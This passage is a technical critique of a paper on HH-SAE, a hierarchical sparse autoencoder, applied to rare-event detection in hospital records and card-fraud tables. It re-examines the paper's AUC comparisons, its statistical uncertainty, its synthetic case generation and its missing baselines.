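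The data are tables, not neural network activations. One table has 29 variables from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, such as laboratory results, vital signs and diagnosis codes. The other has 392 variables from IEEE-CIS, a public set of card transactions. According to *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (2022), the payment company Vesta supplied the transactions for a competition, and 3.5% of the 590,540 in the training files are fraudulent. The columns in these tables already have separate meanings, and there is no host network whose superposed features an autoencoder could recover. HH-SAE's results therefore concern the detection of rare events in tables and don't show whether the design works on a language model.

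### What the 13.46% compares

Wu and colleagues score each part of the model by how well a classifier detects the rare event from that part's output. They measure this with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes AUC as the likelihood that a classifier scores a positive example higher than a negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

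For the hospital records, the classifier is tested on new patients. For the card data, it learns from web transactions and is tested on mobile ones, which Wu and colleagues call zero-shot transfer. These are the main results, most of them with standard deviations across three folds of the data:

| Input to the classifier | Clinical, trained with dense path | Clinical, trained without | Fraud, trained with dense path | Fraud, trained without |
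|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense path | 0.6133 ± 0.026 | – | 0.8726 ± 0.003 | – |
| First sparse layer | 0.6084 ± 0.028 | 0.5686 ± 0.009 | 0.8121 ± 0.008 | 0.8137 |
| Second sparse layer | 0.5381 ± 0.004 | 0.5838 ± 0.009 | 0.8731 ± 0.002 | 0.6864 ± 0.002 |
| Dense path and first layer | 0.6305 ± 0.032 | – | 0.9156 ± 0.004 | – |
| Both sparse layers | Not reported | 0.5515 ± 0.015 | Not reported | 0.7380 ± 0.006 |

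The 13.46% is a difference between two AUCs in the fraud columns:

$$0.8726 - 0.7380 = 0.1346$$

As a relative drop, that would be 15.4%, or 36% of the dense path's lead over guessing.

The larger problem is that the two scores come from different parts of different models. The first is for the dense path of the full model, and the second is for the sparse layers of a model trained without a dense path. The gap could mean that the sparse layers became worse, as Wu and colleagues conclude, or that the dense path detects fraud better than the sparse layers do, whether or not those layers are trained with a dense path.

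### Comparing like with like

We can see what the dense path does for a sparse layer by comparing that layer's scores in the two models. On fraud, the first layer scores 0.8121 with the path and 0.8137 without it. The difference of 0.0016 is a fifth of the standard deviation of the score with the path, so there is no sign that background activity crowds out useful features in this layer.

The second fraud layer, by contrast, scores 0.8731 in the full model and 0.6864 without a dense path. The 0.1867 difference is larger than the one Wu and colleagues emphasise, and it is their best evidence for feature density conflict. It may still have another cause, such as a training run that went badly for this layer. The three folds vary the data, but a different random start could still change the result.

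On the clinical data, the first layer scores 0.040 higher with the dense path, although its standard deviation of 0.028 makes the size of that gain uncertain. The second layer, the combination layer, scores 0.046 lower with the path, a difference several times its standard deviation in either model. If background and rare features were generally in conflict, the combination layer should not score better without background subtraction.

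The fraud table also allows a fairer version of the headline comparison. The dense path and first layer together score 0.9156, and a first layer trained alone scores 0.8137, a drop of 0.1019. We can split this drop into two steps:

$$0.9156 \;\xrightarrow{\text{classifier loses the path}}\; 0.8121 \;\xrightarrow{\text{retraining without the path}}\; 0.8137$$

The whole drop comes from withholding the path's output from the classifier. Retraining the first layer without the path doesn't lower the score further. On the clinical data, withholding the output lowers the AUC by 0.022 and retraining lowers it by another 0.040, so retraining may matter there.

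The dense path is therefore a good fraud detector on its own. It scores 0.06 higher than the first sparse layer and the same as the second, so its contents are hard to describe as noise or clutter. In Deng and colleagues' language model, the dense path also held information about a text's topic.

More than half of the 13.46% difference arises because adding the second layer lowers the score of the model without a dense path. That model scores 0.8137 with the first layer alone and 0.7380 with both. Adding the second layer can't remove information, since a classifier could ignore it. The classifier probably learned patterns from the second layer that held for web transactions but failed on mobile ones. Wu and colleagues also used the second layer to guide their choice of latents for these tests, so a poor second layer may have led to a poor selection. Either way, 0.0757 of the 0.1346 reflects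 how the classifier used the layers, and the model with a dense path scores only 0.0589 higher than the first layer alone in the model without one.

One fraud result holds up well. Adding the first sparse layer to the dense path raises the AUC from 0.8726 to 0.9156, an increase of about ten times the standard deviation of either score. The share of pairs that the classifier puts in the wrong order falls by a third, from 12.7% to 8.4%. The sparse layer contributes something that the 32 dense values lack, though a wider dense path might supply it too.

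### How certain the clinical gain is

The corresponding clinical gain is 0.0172, from 0.6133 to 0.6305. It is smaller than both standard deviations, 0.026 and 0.032, but these describe the spread between folds and not the uncertainty of the averages. For that we need the standard error, which Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives as

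$$SE = \frac{SD}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With three folds, the standard errors are 0.015 and 0.018. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.024, which is larger than the gain.

Both scores come from the same folds, and a fold with difficult patients lowers both, so the gain within each fold could vary much less than the scores do. A 95% confidence interval from three values extends 4.3 standard errors each way, so the gain would be distinguishable from zero if its standard deviation between folds were below about 0.007. The published table doesn't give the gain for each fold, so the result could be a small real gain or chance.

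The small number of cases also limits precision. About 1% of the 25,265 patients in the validation data, or roughly 250, have the rare event. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.63 measured on that many cases has a standard error of about 0.019, not counting variation in training.

### A low-rank path that is wider than its input

The clinical data are also a weak test of the design, because a dense path 32 values wide can copy all 29 clinical variables exactly and leave nothing for the sparse layers. Some other part of training may have prevented this, but checking would require measuring how much variance the path explains by itself. Only the card fraud results test a low-rank background, because those data have 392 variables and a 32-value path could capture only about 8% of a random direction's squared length.

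The sparse layers' capacity is also hard to judge. Wu and colleagues report 94.9% dead latents, which leaves about one in twenty in use. A sparse code can keep most of its latents live, even on medical data. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained two JumpReLU autoencoders on a small transformer that reads the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people, and 7,712 of the 8,192 latents were live. Hierarchical designs may be more prone to dead latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges latents in a tree, lists a high number of dead features among its limitations and attributes them to its rigid structure.

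The ablation's models with and without a dense path may have different numbers of live latents. If the second fraud layer had far fewer live latents without the path, that alone might explain its low score. A method for reviving dead latents could then fix the problem without a dense path.

A layer that keeps $k$ of its $M$ latents on each input has an activity rate of $k/M$. Wu and colleagues' stated sparsity rates don't match their stated $k$ and widths, so a reader can't tell how many latents are active on an input. Without that number, nobody can build a flat dictionary with the same L0 for comparison.

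### Synthetic patients

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used HH-SAE to generate artificial rare cases by changing the activity of chosen groups of second-layer latents. They added these cases to the training data of a classifier and compared the result with other generators, including TabDiff, a diffusion model for tables:

| Training data | AUC | AUPRC | Recall at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
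| Original only | 0.6650 | 0.0213 | 0.2177 |
| With TabDiff cases | 0.6659 | 0.0212 | 0.2151 |
| With HH-SAE cases, no dense path | 0.6724 | 0.0229 | 0.2170 |
| With HH-SAE cases, full model | 0.6729 | 0.0234 | 0.2317 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random classifier's AUPRC equals the share of positive cases, which is about 0.01 here. All four classifiers therefore do about twice as well as guessing. The advertised 9.9% improvement is the increase from 0.0213 to 0.0234. The abstract presents this as an improvement over state-of-the-art generators, but in the table the comparison is with the original data.

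Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the dense path. Without it, HH-SAE still scores 0.0229, which keeps 0.0016 of the total gain of 0.0021. The remaining 0.0005 is about half the reported standard deviation of 0.001. The path more clearly improves recall at 90% specificity, the share of cases caught when one in ten healthy patients triggers a false alarm. Recall rises from 0.2170 to 0.2317, an increase of about twice its standard deviation. Among 250 cases, that would be three or four more patients caught.

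Beating the other generators is also an easy test, so the classifier trained on the original data is the more useful standard. CTGAN, an older generator in the same comparison, lowered AUPRC to 0.0200. Han and Wu (2026), in *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, also found that artificial fraud cases from CTGAN lowered the AUPRC of their best combination of models, from 0.669 to 0.612 on the IEEE-CIS transactions. They suspect that their setup treated category codes, such as card and address identifiers, as ordinary numbers.

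### The 45 recovered patients

Wu and colleagues illustrate the value of combinations with 45 patients they call "invisible". Classifiers using the dense path or the first sparse layer gave each of these patients a probability below 0.5, but the second layer identified them. Three second-layer latents account for all 45 patients (19, 15 and 11). One links blood acidity and bicarbonate to markers of diabetic complications.

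The outcome defines this group, so the second layer is right about every member by construction. Any additional classifier will catch some cases that others missed. If the first two classifiers had missed 90 cases, tossing a coin for every patient would recover 45 of them on average, but it would also flag half of the healthy patients. The clinical second layer has an AUC of 0.5381, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss.

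A proper count includes the patients without the disease. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the net reclassification improvement, which does this for a new risk model:

$$\mathrm{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up} \mid \text{case}) - P(\text{down} \mid \text{case})\big] + \big[P(\text{down} \mid \text{non-case}) - P(\text{up} \mid \text{non-case})\big]$$

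"Up" means that the new model moves a patient to a higher risk category. Moving 45 of about 250 cases up adds 0.18 to the overall score. If no one moves down, the score is positive only when fewer than 18% of the 25,000 non-cases, or 4,500 people, also move up. At that threshold, there are 100 false alarms for each case moved up. The example doesn't include the number of non-cases who moved up.

The clinical groups also need a comparison with another grouping method. Wu and colleagues divide 3,820 diabetic patients into three types by their second-layer activity: one with failing kidneys, one stable, and one with unstable blood sugar. The types are believable, but any method that groups patients by laboratory results might find them.

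Antal and colleagues show how to check such an interpretation. For each latent, they calculate the context expected from the diagnoses on which it fires. One latent fires on acid reflux, and patients who also have gastritis account for 99.6% of its activity, compared with 31.2% expected from the diagnoses alone, so it does distinguish a kind of reflux patient. Another latent detected events dated 1 July, a placeholder date for self-reported diagnoses, which shows that a cluster of medical records can reflect how someone filled them in.

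### Baselines on the original variables

All of HH-SAE's scores in the main table come from its own codes, and a classifier trained on the original variables might do better. In the synthetic-data experiment, a classifier trained on the original clinical data had an AUC of 0.6650, above the 0.6305 of HH-SAE's best combination. The two experiments may use different classifiers and splits, so a direct comparison is still needed.

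Han and Wu's results give a rough idea of how well classifiers can do with the card variables and no autoencoder. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8327, a random forest 0.9048 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, 0.9343. HH-SAE's 0.9156 is in the same range. But Han and Wu split the transactions at random, so their test data resembled their training data. HH-SAE's classifier had to transfer from web to mobile transactions, which is probably harder, so we can't tell from these numbers which approach would do better on the same split.

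Their results also show that classifiers with similar AUC can differ widely in AUPRC. A nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear one had AUCs of 0.808 and 0.803, but AUPRCs of 0.413 and 0.213. HH-SAE's main table reports no AUPRC for fraud, though someone who has to investigate every alert would need it.

Sparse codes can lose information that simpler inputs keep. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders on the activations of a network that reads coded medical events, including those in MIMIC-IV. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of each stay. Predictions from the sparse codes had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.864 from a simple count of the recorded events and 0.914 from the network's full activations. On another hospital dataset, the sparse codes beat the count (0.871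 against 0.827) but not the activations.

The choice of data window could reverse the ranking. When Sainsbury and colleagues used each patient's whole stay, the sparse codes ranked first on MIMIC-IV with an AUC of 0.997. Records from the end of a stay can contain signs of the outcome itself, such as orders for comfort care.

A shift from web to mobile transactions doesn't necessarily favour sparse features either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on eight text datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for instance in its language. Classifiers on sparse codes often transferred worse than logistic regression on the activations. Their sparse codes also gave no advantage on average when one class was rare, down to 5% of examples.

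### The missing runs

With so few input variables, the experiments that would resolve these questions are small:

| Missing run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Original variables, with the same splits and classifier | Whether HH-SAE's codes add anything to the data they start from |
| Both sparse layers of the full model | Whether training with the dense path improves the two layers together |
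| Dense path with the second layer, and all three parts | Whether the second layer adds anything to the path or to the first layer |
| A sparse-only model with as many weights, active values and live latents | Whether the path helps because it is dense or because it adds capacity |
| A clinical path much narrower than 29 values | Whether a low-rank background helps on the hospital records |
| The same model with unweighted reconstruction | How much of the detection comes from using labels in training |
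| Several random starts for each version | Whether the second fraud layer's low score is typical |

The second run in the table does not require a new autoencoder. Wu and colleagues already have the full model, so they could score its two sparse layers together and compare the result with 0.7380.
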